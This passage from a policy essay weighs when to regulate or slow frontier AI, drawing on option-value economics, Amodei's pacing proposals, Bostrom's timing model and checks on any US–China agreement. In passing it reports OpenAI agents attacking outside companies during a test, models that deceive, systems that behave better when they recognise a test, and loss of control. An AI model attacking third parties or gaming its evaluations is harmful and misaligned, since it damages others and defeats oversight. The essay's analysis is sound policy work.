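| 2.5 hours | 6% | 45% |
| 5 hours | 11% | 69% |
| 10 hours | 20% | 89% |
| 20 hours | 33% | 98% |
| 40 hours | 50% | 99.9% |

A hospital that needed a one-hour job done correctly 99% of the time would have to wait for a model with a 99-hour horizon. On these assumptions, the crime becomes practical several doublings of the horizon before the medical use does.

The table also shows that equal steps in capability don't add equal amounts of harm. The first two doublings raise the attacker's chance by 44 percentage points and the next two by only 11. Real attempts would be less independent than in this calculation, since GPT-5 failed every time on a third of the tasks near its limit. Companies can also use the same models to find and fix their weaknesses first. So nine doublings while a law is being passed could add a great deal of harm or very little, depending on which tasks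 become possible and whether attackers or companies do them first.

### Inertia or disagreement?

How an institution responds once people start looking at a problem can show whether inattention or disagreement was slowing it down. If the cause was inattention, the institution should act soon, whereas members who disagree will make proposals without reaching decisions.

By that test, Congress's delay on frontier AI in 2026 is mostly due to disagreement. Alarming incidents over the summer got members' attention, and members quickly wrote bills, but the bills differ on basic questions, such as whether a company should need permission to release a model. Members have also disagreed about whether federal law should replace state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. A year later the first version of the FRONTIER Act would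 have overridden parts of the laws in California and New York. According to Transformer, none of the three proposals now before Congress would override stronger state laws, so the disagreement has narrowed at least on this point.

Disagreement also caused California's year of delay. Newsom objected that the first bill singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them for something risky, and the legislature later passed a different law.

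The talks on autonomous weapons are an extreme case. They work by consensus, so every government is a veto player in Tsebelis's sense, and the one that wants least can determine how quickly the talks move. A better-organised secretariat would not have made much difference. The United States proposed taking five years to reach a non-binding agreement, and Russia has resisted binding rules.

The EU's postponement was partly due to a shortage of capacity. The bodies that write technical standards for high-risk systems were behind schedule, so companies had no standards to follow. But many politicians and companies also wanted lighter rules to help Europe compete, and the missing standards gave them a good reason to ask for more time.

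Institutional delay is easiest to see when nearly everyone agrees. In June 2024 senators introduced the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. The Senate passed it unanimously that December, but the bill lapsed because the House had not voted when the term ended. Its sponsors reintroduced it in January 2025, the Senate passed it again, and the House approved it by 409 votes to 2. It became law in May, about five months later than it might have if the House had voted before the term ended.

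## When is it better to wait before making rules?

Nobody learned anything from the five-month delay to the Take It Down Act, because nearly every member of Congress already agreed on what the law should do. In other cases, a legislature that waits may learn that a feared harm is not real, or that it calls for a different rule from the one first proposed. Since the 1970s, economists have worked out when such learning is worth the delay.

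### Roads, forests and rules

The French economist Claude Henry, in *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974), considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the road is worth 10 and the forest is equally likely to turn out to be worth 0 or 18. The forest's average value is 9, so a planner who compares averages builds the road. A planner who waits to see how much people come to value the forest can build the road if the forest is worth 0 and keep the trees if it is worth 18, which gives 14 on average. The extra 4 is the *option value*, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Waiting is better if the benefits lost by not having the road in the meantime are worth less than 4.

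Henry proved that planners who replace each uncertain value with its average make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind taking risks. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, reached the same conclusion about building on wild land. Both results covered simple cases, such as all-or-nothing choices. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, found that the conclusion also holds widely when a planner can choose how much to build, with a few exceptions they consider unimportant in practice.

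A company that publishes an AI model for anyone to download can't take it back, which seems to be a reason for caution. But a rule can also be hard to undo, since repealing it doesn't return the money companies spent to comply. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, points out that lasting damage is a reason to act sooner, while costs that nobody can recover are a reason to wait.

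In his example, a government can pay $2 billion to stop emissions of a pollutant. Each tonne in the environment does $20 of damage a year, and in ten years the government will learn whether the figure from then on is $10 or $30. By ordinary cost-benefit analysis, acting now has a net gain of $0.5 billion. But waiting ten years, and then acting only if the damage is high, gains $87 million more. If the pollutant breaks down at 1% a year instead of 2%, acting now is better by $162 million, because more of the pollution from those ten years remains.

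Pindyck also finds that greater uncertainty can favour waiting. If the damage per tonne will turn out to be either $0 or $40, the average is still $20, but waiting is then worth $506 million more than acting immediately. A government that waits avoids spending $2 billion if the damage turns out to be $0. This holds only if the average stays the same and the government can still act usefully in ten years.

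### A rule that costs 10

A smaller invented example makes the trade-off easier to see. A rule costs 10. There is a 20% chance that it prevents a harm of 100, and otherwise the harm isn't real and the rule achieves nothing. Never acting costs 20 on average, so the rule is worth having. The government can pass it now, or wait to learn whether the harm is real and pass it only then. If *s* is the share of the harm done before the response takes effect, waiting costs on average

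0.2 × (10 + 100*s*) = 2 + 20*s*

Acting now costs 10, so waiting is better if *s* is below 0.4.

| Share of the harm done before the response | Average cost of waiting | Cost of acting now |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 10 |
| 20% | 6 | 10 |
| 40% | 10 | 10 |
| 70% | 16 | 10 |
| 100% | 22 | 10 |

The 22 includes the loss from making a rule too late to prevent anything. A government that saw it was too late and made no rule would still lose 20 on average.

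A worse harm isn't always a stronger reason to act early. If the harm is ten times as bad and its probability stays at 20%, waiting is better only if *s* is below 0.04. But if the harm is ten times as bad and a tenth as likely, the threshold rises slightly, to 0.49, because the government is even more likely to find that it never needed the rule.

The threshold also depends on whether the government can undo the rule. If it could recover half the cost of an unnecessary rule by repealing it, acting now would cost only 6 on average, and waiting would be better only if *s* were below 0.2. Waiting has no advantage if the government learns nothing in the meantime, since it will face the same choice later with some of the harm already done.

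Much of the dispute about when to regulate AI is about *s*, so two people can agree on how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, and still disagree about whether to wait. If the harm in the example builds up evenly over ten years, a response that works within four years is soon enough. The response to the invented house-buying fraud took four and a half years, and with that delay the loss from waiting would be 11. The time taken to learn the truth and the time taken to act both count, so a government that learns the truth in a year and then takes four years to act has waited too long.

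*s* may be small for software that unfairly rejects some job applicants, because the harm grows slowly and employers can stop using the software. An engineered virus could do most of its damage within months. If people permanently lost control of AI systems, *s* would be close to 1 by definition, since nobody could respond afterwards.

### Waiting to use AI

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how long society should wait before using a new technology, rather than before regulating one. In their model, an old technology improves by 2% a year, and each sector of the economy can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology has a 20% chance of turning out to be disastrous, after 20 years on average. If it does, half of the sectors using it can't switch back, and the damage in each is one to five times what the technology produces there.

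Every year without a disaster is good news. After *t* years, the chance that a disaster is still to come is

0.2e^(−*t*/20) / (0.8 + 0.2e^(−*t*/20))

which falls from 20% to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40. The best plan is therefore to start with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage, and to add the others as the danger comes to look less likely. In the example that Acemoglu and Lensman calculate, this takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year.

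If the technology improves by 3.8% a year, the best adoption plan takes almost 60 years. Faster progress is a reason for slower adoption in this model because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. A short delay also sacrifices relatively little when most of the benefits lie far in the future. The result reverses for sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, so it depends on expecting very large harms.

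In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, companies adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. A social media platform, for example, might profit from AI disinformation that harms democracy. In the model, a government can improve matters by taxing the technology's use or by keeping it out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date. The value of keeping options open is therefore a reason for early rules in this case, if the government has some idea which sectors are dangerous.

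The 40 and 60 years are illustrations, not forecasts. Acemoglu and Lensman chose the 20% by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, and they stress how uncertain all such numbers are. They also assume that the technology improves at the same rate even if hardly anyone uses it. But AI companies fund some of their research with customer revenue, so slow adoption could delay the benefits by more than it does in the model.

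The model also assumes that people learn about the danger equally fast no matter how widely they use the technology. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, shows that the conclusion can reverse without this assumption. If regulators discover harms mainly by seeing AI in use, faster adoption generally reveals both the harms and the benefits sooner. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* gives misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as examples of harms that are hard to judge in a laboratory.

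Schools are a good test of this disagreement because Acemoglu and Lensman also use them as an example. They worry that once schools rely on language models, it may be impossible to remove the models, even if pupils turn out to learn less. Both concerns seem right, and together they favour trying AI in some schools before using it in all of them. Learning through use makes much less sense when the first instance of harm would be severe.

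In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Gans finds that making companies pay for harm afterwards often works better than restricting them in advance. Liability lets a government wait without leaving companies free to ignore the danger. But it is weaker against the largest harms, since a company that causes damage of twice what it is worth can pay for at most half of it.

### If AI spreads slowly

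The best-known argument that society has time is *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to matter as much as electricity did, but over decades. A better model changes little until someone turns it into a useful product, people learn to use it, and organisations change how they work. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, until their owners redesigned them around production lines.

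Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the signs it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Narayanan and Kapoor also looked at about 50 kinds of software that make predictions about individuals, such as who will commit a crime, and found that most still use decades-old statistical methods. But existing rules, such as those for medical devices, cause some of this slowness, so it isn't an argument for having no rules.

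Their figures on general use come from August 2024, when 40% of American adults used generative AI but it assisted with at most 3.5% of working hours. The evidence from 2026 still mostly fits their view of the economy. The journalist Derek Thompson examines their argument in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). According to Narayanan and Kapoor's summary, he found that economic growth has been about average, American unemployment is below 5%, and employment and wages are rising even in jobs that seemed easy to automate. The survey of executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite also found little effect on most firms.

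These figures describe the effects of past AI systems, and firms have had only months to adapt to models that can do a day's programming. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect the effects to stay gradual anyway. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they explain that their argument doesn't depend on AI progress slowing down, so METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving faster doesn't refute it. A sudden jump in the amount of work firms hand over to AI would be much stronger evidence against it.

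Thompson is less convinced about safety, where the argument from slow adoption doesn't apply because criminals don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this in their reply to Thompson, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). They instead base their case against restricting models on *resilience*, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it.

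Narayanan and Kapoor point out that programs for finding software flaws have outperformed people for years, and that anyone can download them. Defenders have benefited more than attackers, because they know their own systems better and can fix what they find. They also estimate that freely available models are only months behind the best ones, so restricting the leading companies would not keep a dangerous ability rare for long. They would rather help schools, hospitals and power grid operators find weaknesses in their systems, and make it harder to buy the materials for a biological weapon.

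A few months could still be valuable if defenders used them well, and Narayanan and Kapoor agree that testing models before release might provide that time. They admit that the American government has done little to build resilience and is bad at work that needs many agencies to cooperate. This weakens their case for waiting, because a hospital that nobody has helped to protect could suffer most of the harm before anyone responds. *Radical Optionality* argues that governments should build up their capacity to govern AI now, whether they are optimistic or pessimistic about it, and Narayanan and Kapoor's position requires much the same.

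### What a premature rule can cost

In the 1990s the American government treated strong encryption as a weapon because criminals and foreign governments could use it to hide their messages. Narayanan and Kapoor recount that the government restricted exports, proposed that all encryption include a way in for the authorities, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released encryption software.

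To comply with U.S. export restrictions, American companies sold foreign customers deliberately weakened encryption. In 1995 a French researcher broke one of the weak keys in about eight days using ordinary workstations. The government had dropped most of the restrictions by 2000, after court rulings and pressure from industry, and strong encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. But many websites kept supporting the weak versions. In 2015 researchers discovered that attackers could trick modern browsers into using them, so even people who had never been subject to the restrictions were still at risk fifteen years later.

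The total harm from this is hard to estimate, and the government had some reason for its fear, since criminals do use encryption. The case shows the risk of restricting a technology that people also need to protect themselves. But we can't tell from this case, or from the false alarms over food safety, how often early rules go wrong.

Rules can also set categories too early. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a law that labels all AI in insurance "high-risk", whether it decides if a claim is paid or only reads scanned forms. Once companies have organised themselves around such a label, changing it is expensive. Narayanan and Kapoor don't conclude that governments should avoid regulation, and they note that clear rules for small drones in 2016 led many more American businesses to use drones.

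### Transparency first, then binding rules

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has argued at different times for waiting and for acting. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published on 10 June 2026, he explains that in 2023 and 2024 his company expected serious dangers from AI but didn't know what form they would take. A detailed law written then could easily have required a lot of useless paperwork and missed the main risks.

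He bases this partly on his experience with Anthropic's voluntary safety policy. He says a fixed list of requirements for future models is likely to direct 95% of the effort towards things that turn out to matter very little. Laws are harder to rewrite than a company's own policy, so Anthropic supported laws that mainly require transparency, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

In the example of the rule that costs 10, waiting with a reporting law in place can be better than either acting now or simply waiting. Suppose that without reporting, half of the harm would be done before the government responded. Waiting would then cost 12, so acting now, at 10, would be better. If a reporting law that costs 1 let the government respond when only a fifth of the harm had been done, the total would fall to 7.

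By June 2026 Amodei thought the risks had become clear enough for binding rules, mainly because of the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview. He proposed that outside testers examine the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block a model that failed, as American regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of seeking strict rules to protect its own lead. That accusation is a reason to check who would gain from each rule, but it doesn't show that the rules are wrong.

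The weakness of this plan is the delay between seeing a risk clearly and having a rule that works. Amodei worried in June that governments were already at least a year behind, and six months later Congress still hasn't passed a law on frontier AI. Transparency shortens that delay only if companies disclose what officials need to know, and METR thought Anthropic's August report understated how much the company's research had sped up. It may have been right not to write detailed rules in 2023, but a government that chose to wait should have had a draft law and people to enforce it ready by 2026.

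For medicines, Amodei mainly worries that slow regulation will hold back the benefits. A new drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through the American or European approval system, which is based on the assumption that most candidates will fail. If AI produces many more promising drugs, the agencies may not be able to review them all promptly. If a hypothetical drug would save 5,000 lives a year, an unnecessary delay of two years would mean 10,000 deaths that the drug could have prevented.

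Amodei wants the agencies to decide now what evidence would persuade them to replace some tests, such as toxicity tests in several animal species, with AI simulations. They could then drop those tests as soon as the simulations proved reliable. Until then the tests are still needed, partly because the simulations have to be checked against their results.

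## What would be gained and lost by slowing AI down?

If governments can't write and enforce rules much faster, AI companies could improve their models more slowly instead. Researchers and regulators would have more time to deal with the risks, but the benefits of AI, such as the new medicines Amodei expects, would arrive later.

In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of the leading AI companies asked the American government to prepare for this. In their letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), they warned that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than people can understand or control it. The signers included OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. By that evening about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's had signed, according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

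*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signers want help building the tools to slow AI if it ever becomes necessary, but have not yet asked anyone to slow down. They say competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone, and that nobody yet has a way to slow everyone at once.

### Amodei's speed limit

In September the head of Anthropic went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should slow down now (Amodei, 2026). He was convinced because AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and because a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside companies during a test in July.

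He proposes three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. Each frontier company would let outside evaluators, such as METR, work inside it with employee-like access to check how it trains its models and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way. Democratic governments would also try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to letting in outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else.

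In November, Amodei (2026) turned this into an outline for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Under the outline, which Parekh (2026) summarises in *AI*, companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or use it internally. The government or licensed testers could block a model's training as well as its release. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait before using it to help build the next one. Amodei suggests that the law set this wait at 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has started with a 14-day wait of its own, during which it can still use the new model for safety and security work.

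The more useful the new model is, the more such a wait slows a company. Suppose the new model would make AI research 30% faster than the previous model did. In a 90-day wait, the company does work that would have taken 69 days with the new model, so it loses 21 days. If the new model would make research three times as fast, the company loses 60 days. With a 14-day wait, it loses about three days in the first case and nine in the second.

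The rule therefore has little effect while AI is only a useful assistant, but a large effect if AI takes over the research. If AI could build its own successor in a week, a company that had to wait 90 days each time could do this fewer than four times a year, compared with 17 times if the wait were 14 days. A company might still avoid the wait by making many small improvements, none of them significant enough to trigger it.

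Anthropic has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to better protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

### Why now and not in 2023?

Amodei thinks the pause that people called for in 2023 made little sense at the time because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models could not yet act coherently on their own, deceive people to any significant extent or carry out cyberattacks. Studying them to learn about the dangers of later systems would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can study. He believes researchers could greatly reduce the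 risk of something going seriously wrong if a slowdown gave them an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities.

AI also makes researchers faster. One commenter quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* used to think slowing down was pointless, but changed his mind after seeing how much AI agents had sped up the best safety researchers he knows. He still thinks a year's pause after GPT-2, released in 2019, would have changed nothing.

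This reasoning could justify putting off a slowdown indefinitely, since next year's models will be even better to study and more helpful. Amodei can avoid that conclusion only because he believes the danger is now close. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like OpenAI's could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

His argument about 2023 is also more about research than government. Even when models were weak, legislatures could have put extra time to use, for instance by hiring people who understood the technology.

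### The case for stopping altogether

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who have long warned that AI could destroy humanity, think pacing is far too weak. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), as summarised in Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), proposes a treaty banning advanced AI worldwide, along with the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. The treaty would have no end date, although Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) after a very long delay.

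Soares complained that the July letter was too soft. He says experts disagree about whether AI has a 2–20% or a more than 90% chance of destroying civilisation, and that a bridge would close immediately if engineers disagreed like this about its safety. He also doubts that better security or oversight could restrain AI that was rapidly improving itself. Some signatories hold views close to his. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world may soon urgently want an international slowdown or an indefinite ban, and should prepare for both.

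Whether an extra year or two is enough depends on how quickly research makes AI safer. If the risk of catastrophe starts at 90% and each year of research removes a tenth of the remaining risk, two years would lower it to 73%, which is still a very good reason not to build the system. If each year removes half the remaining risk, two years would lower it to about 23%, and a few more would lower it much further. Amodei's hopes for a year or two depend on something like the faster rate, but nobody has measured the actual rate.

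Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are too great to give up, and that careful companies can build AI safely. He says Anthropic would stop building AI if it no longer believed that last claim. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts the claim more than he argues for it. Amodei and Soares differ mainly on this point, since few people would want the benefits if they expected the attempt to kill everyone.

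Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, opposes a pause because the world might have to resume development later from a worse position. He prefers pacing because it lets people adjust the speed of development, but he points out that no one has worked out how it would work in practice. Unless someone does so soon, he expects policymakers to adopt a flawed version in a crisis.

### What a year's delay costs

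About 60 million people, or 0.7% of the world's 8.2 billion, die each year. Suppose that advanced AI would prevent all of these deaths if it went well and kill everyone if it went badly. Among people alive today, a year's delay then saves more lives than it loses only if it cuts the risk of everyone dying by more than about 0.7 percentage points. For example, a year of research that cut the risk from 20% to 18% would save 164 million lives on average, well above the 60 million lost to the delay. A year that cut it from 2% to 1.8% would save only 16 million.

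Bostrom develops this idea into a model. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The patient may die during the operation but will die without it, and waiting for a better surgeon has its own risk. He rejects the common comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, because people who don't play Russian roulette are safe.

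His simplest version allows only two options, to launch superintelligence now or never. People have 40 years left to live on average. If superintelligence goes well, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. A launch then raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone, *x*, satisfies

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

or *x* below about 97%. If success brought only 20 extra years, the limit would be 33%.

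The 97% figure is easy to misread as a risk that people should accept. It assumes that 1,400 years of life are exactly 35 times as good as 40, but few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. It also compares launching only with never launching, but most people who want a slowdown would like to launch later, when the risk is lower.

Bostrom's next version allows for that. Let *p* be the risk if the launch happened today, *r* the yearly rate at which safety research reduces it, *m*₀ the death rate before the launch and *m*₁ the death rate after a successful one. The best time to wait is

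*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

and if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best plan is to launch at once.

| Share of remaining risk that research removes each year | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | launch at once | launch at once | launch at once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
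| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

In the model, the best wait is longest when research lowers the risk at a moderate pace. If research is very fast, the risk soon falls enough to launch, and if it is very slow, people die during the wait while the risk barely falls. If research didn't lower the risk at all, the best choice would be to launch at once even with a 95% risk, though not with a 99% risk.

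These waits are sensitive to the model's inputs, mostly in ways that favour waiting longer. The model gives everyone a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year, which implies an average of 40 more years of life. The real rate today is 0.7%, because most people are young and at low risk. It would rise as they aged, so 1% might be a fair figure for the next decade or so. At 1%, the table's 8-month wait becomes more than eight years. If superintelligence gave people 60 years instead of 1,400, the wait in the same case would be about 11 years. But with a 5% risk and the same 10% rate of research progress, the 1% death rate still leads to an immediate launch.

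Other changes matter less. If people value future years 3% less for each year they are away, the best wait grows from 8 months to 2.6 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good as life now, the best plan is again to launch at once. A treatment for ageing that didn't depend on superintelligence would make the best wait much longer, because people could then expect to live long enough to benefit from a safer launch.

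### A short pause near the end

In a more detailed version, Bostrom assumes that safety research speeds up once the actual system exists, because researchers can test it, watch it fail and use it to help them. Progress would be very fast for weeks or months, quite fast for about another year, and then slower. In many of his cases the best plan, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to build the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment.

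He also considers basing the launch decision on safety tests. Launching early if a system keeps passing and waiting if it keeps failing is then better than choosing a date in advance. This works only if the system doesn't behave better when it recognises a test.

Bostrom's conclusion is closer than it seems to Amodei's call to slow down now. Amodei thinks researchers can already learn what they need from current models, so in Bostrom's terms the ship is nearly in the harbour. Someone who expects the first superintelligence to work very differently from today's models has more reason to slow down later instead. But if AI starts to build its successors within months, there may be little time between the two stages, and a company that hasn't prepared to stop may be unable to.

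### Whose lives count?

All of this counts only people alive now. In his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom asked a similar question with future people included, and came to nearly the opposite answer. A civilisation that spread through space could contain an enormous number of people, so each year of delay loses many possible lives. But the galaxies will last for billions of years. If humanity's future is a billion years long, a delay of ten million years loses 1% of it, and is worth accepting if it cuts the risk of losing everything by just one percentage point.

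By the same reasoning, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by one in a billion, but that threshold is too low because other disasters could strike during the delay. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) argues that a delay reduces the total risk only if the danger from AI is high compared with the dangers AI could help to prevent, such as engineered diseases. Ord's estimate of the risk from engineered pandemics is equivalent to about 0.03% a year. If safe superintelligence would end that risk, each year of delay has to cut the risk from AI by more than about 0.03 percentage points to reduce the total risk.

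| What counts | Smallest cut in risk that repays a year's delay, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| People alive now, if AI would prevent every death | 0.7 |
| The same, with humanity's survival valued as highly as all their lives together | 0.4 |
| All future people, if AI would also end the risk from engineered pandemics | 0.03 |
| All future people, if there were no other risks | 0.0000001 |

Two people could agree on every fact about AI and still differ by thirty years on how long to delay it. Suppose both start with a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year. If one counts only people alive now, another year's delay is worthwhile until the risk falls to about 7%, which takes ten years. If the other counts all future people and includes Ord's estimate of pandemic risk, another year's delay is worthwhile until the risk falls to about 0.3%, which takes forty years.

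Most people's values are probably somewhere between these two. People alive today often want their grandchildren to have a future, and many would regret the end of humanity even if everyone now alive had a long and happy life first. A life-expectancy calculation leaves these wishes out. Bostrom warns in an opening note to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that any final judgment would have to take other important factors into account.

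Even people alive now have different interests. Someone who is 85 or seriously ill may not live to see a later, safer launch, so Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier date. But in *Full speed ahead*, a 58-year-old writer calls the case for acceleration abhorrent and fears that AI will kill him before he is 65.

### How a slowdown could backfire

Bostrom lists many ways a badly designed pause could do harm. If it came too early and nothing happened, people would be less willing to pause again when it mattered. An exemption for national security could move the work into secret military projects. If the ban covered training but not chips, the first company to resume could suddenly train a far larger model. For instance, if the available computing power doubled each year, a three-year pause would end with an eightfold jump, and people would have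 had no practice with the models in between. A temporary pause could also become permanent, and a strict worldwide ban might need a control system that threatened freedom in other ways.

A company that pauses by using up part of its lead avoids most of these problems, since the pause ends when a rival catches up. Anthropic's six-week delay is a pause of this kind, and it is very limited for the same reason.

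A slowdown would have a financial cost too. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that roughly 40% of the American stock market is now tied to expectations about AI. Investors' potential losses make it harder for politicians to support a slowdown, but they are not a reason to accept a serious risk of catastrophe.

### China and the problem of checking

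Many American officials and companies fear that a slowdown would let China take the lead. Anthropic wrote in a June post that a slowdown could make everyone less safe if it "simply lets the least cautious actors catch up technologically" (quoted in BizPac Review, *Anthropic calls for slowdown in global AI development*, 2026).

According to Parekh, Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. If they improved their models at four-fifths of the usual speed while Chinese companies didn't slow down, a six-month lead would last two and a half years. At half speed, it would last one year. Amodei's extra year or two is longer than the lead, so the United States can't gain that much time alone without falling behind.

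*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) replies that China would slow down too. Chinese companies train their models partly on the outputs of American ones, and they would have fewer American advances to steal. Suppose half of China's progress depends on American progress. If American companies slowed to four-fifths of their current speed, Chinese companies would slow to nine-tenths of theirs, and the six-month lead would last five years, instead of the two and a half it would last if China didn't slow down. Nobody knows the true share, and Chinese companies would probably do more of their own research if there were less to copy. Amodei also wants tighter controls on chip exports to China, which would lengthen the lead directly but might make an agreement harder to reach.

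Any agreement would also need a way to check that both sides kept to it. Anthropic's June proposal for a worldwide mechanism had few details, but Scientific American reports that it cited treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model. Inspectors can count missiles, but they would find it harder to tell what a data centre is doing, because the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions. A total halt would be easier to check than a slower pace, since inspectors would only need to confirm that the largest centres were idle, as Bostrom suggests for a short joint pause between the United States and China.

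A waiting period is harder still to verify, because an inspector has to know what researchers are using a model for. Evaluators inside the companies could find this out, so Amodei calls placing them there the key step for checking any promise to slow down. Getting American evaluators into a Chinese company, or Chinese evaluators into Anthropic, would be harder.

### Who should set the pace?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes the rules for its own benefit, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) made a similar charge in September, although Karpf, unlike Sacks, wants stricter control of the industry. He believes Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to Anthropic's commercial ambitions. The company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares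 to the public, and Amodei was not worried enough to postpone the sale. Karpf also argues that Amodei wants the government to require the tests and audits that Anthropic already carries out, which would cost its rivals more.

That suspicion is fair for the testing rules but fits the waiting period less well, because the wait would most hurt whichever company has the most capable model. The plan would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so it would not burden small competitors. Mowshowitz also quotes Amodei's view that states should be free to pass stricter laws and that obeying the new rules should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company mainly seeking protection would probably have asked for the opposite.

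Karpf's criticism of the evaluators is stronger. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors are backed by a government that can impose fines. Karpf expects that an evaluator who works in Anthropic's offices for a fifth of its employees' pay will eventually apply for a job there. He thinks this would resemble the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company that collapsed after an accounting scandal. The November plan would address part of this criticism by giving the government power to block a model, but Congress hasn't granted that power and Anthropic's present evaluators don't have it.

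Even honest and well-paid evaluators could not settle how much risk is worth taking for earlier cures. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, an earlier attempt to calculate the best time to launch, finds that it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few per cent, but that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more. A company head or an ageing ruler might therefore choose an earlier date than most people would want, even if they judged the danger correctly.

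*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes that a citizens' assembly decide how fast frontier AI advances. The assembly would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of companies and governments. Its members could weigh the interests of an 85-year-old patient against those of a newborn child, which no company has a mandate to do. Governments would still have to enforce the pace it chose, because the assembly couldn't shut down data centres itself.

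## What helps institutions act in time?

Any agreed limit on the pace of AI would need frequent changes as AI improved, but governments usually take years to change an international agreement. The treaty that protects the ozone layer is an exception, because its members can tighten it without negotiating a new one.

### A treaty that its members can tighten

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in spray cans and refrigerators, were drifting into the upper atmosphere and releasing chlorine that destroys ozone. The ozone layer blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) describes what followed. American consumers cut their demand for spray cans by more than half, and in 1978 the US government banned CFCs in most of them. But an executive at DuPont, the largest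 producer, called the theory "purely speculative". European governments thought the evidence too weak to justify the cost, and international talks achieved little for years.

In 1985 scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by 40% since 1957. DuPont was making progress on CFC substitutes by the following year and came out in favour of international limits. In September 1987, thirteen years after the first warning, governments meeting in Montreal agreed to halve CFC use by 1998. Talbot explains in *Recent Developments in the Montreal Protocol* that they signed when scientists only suspected that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole, and that strong evidence came a month later.

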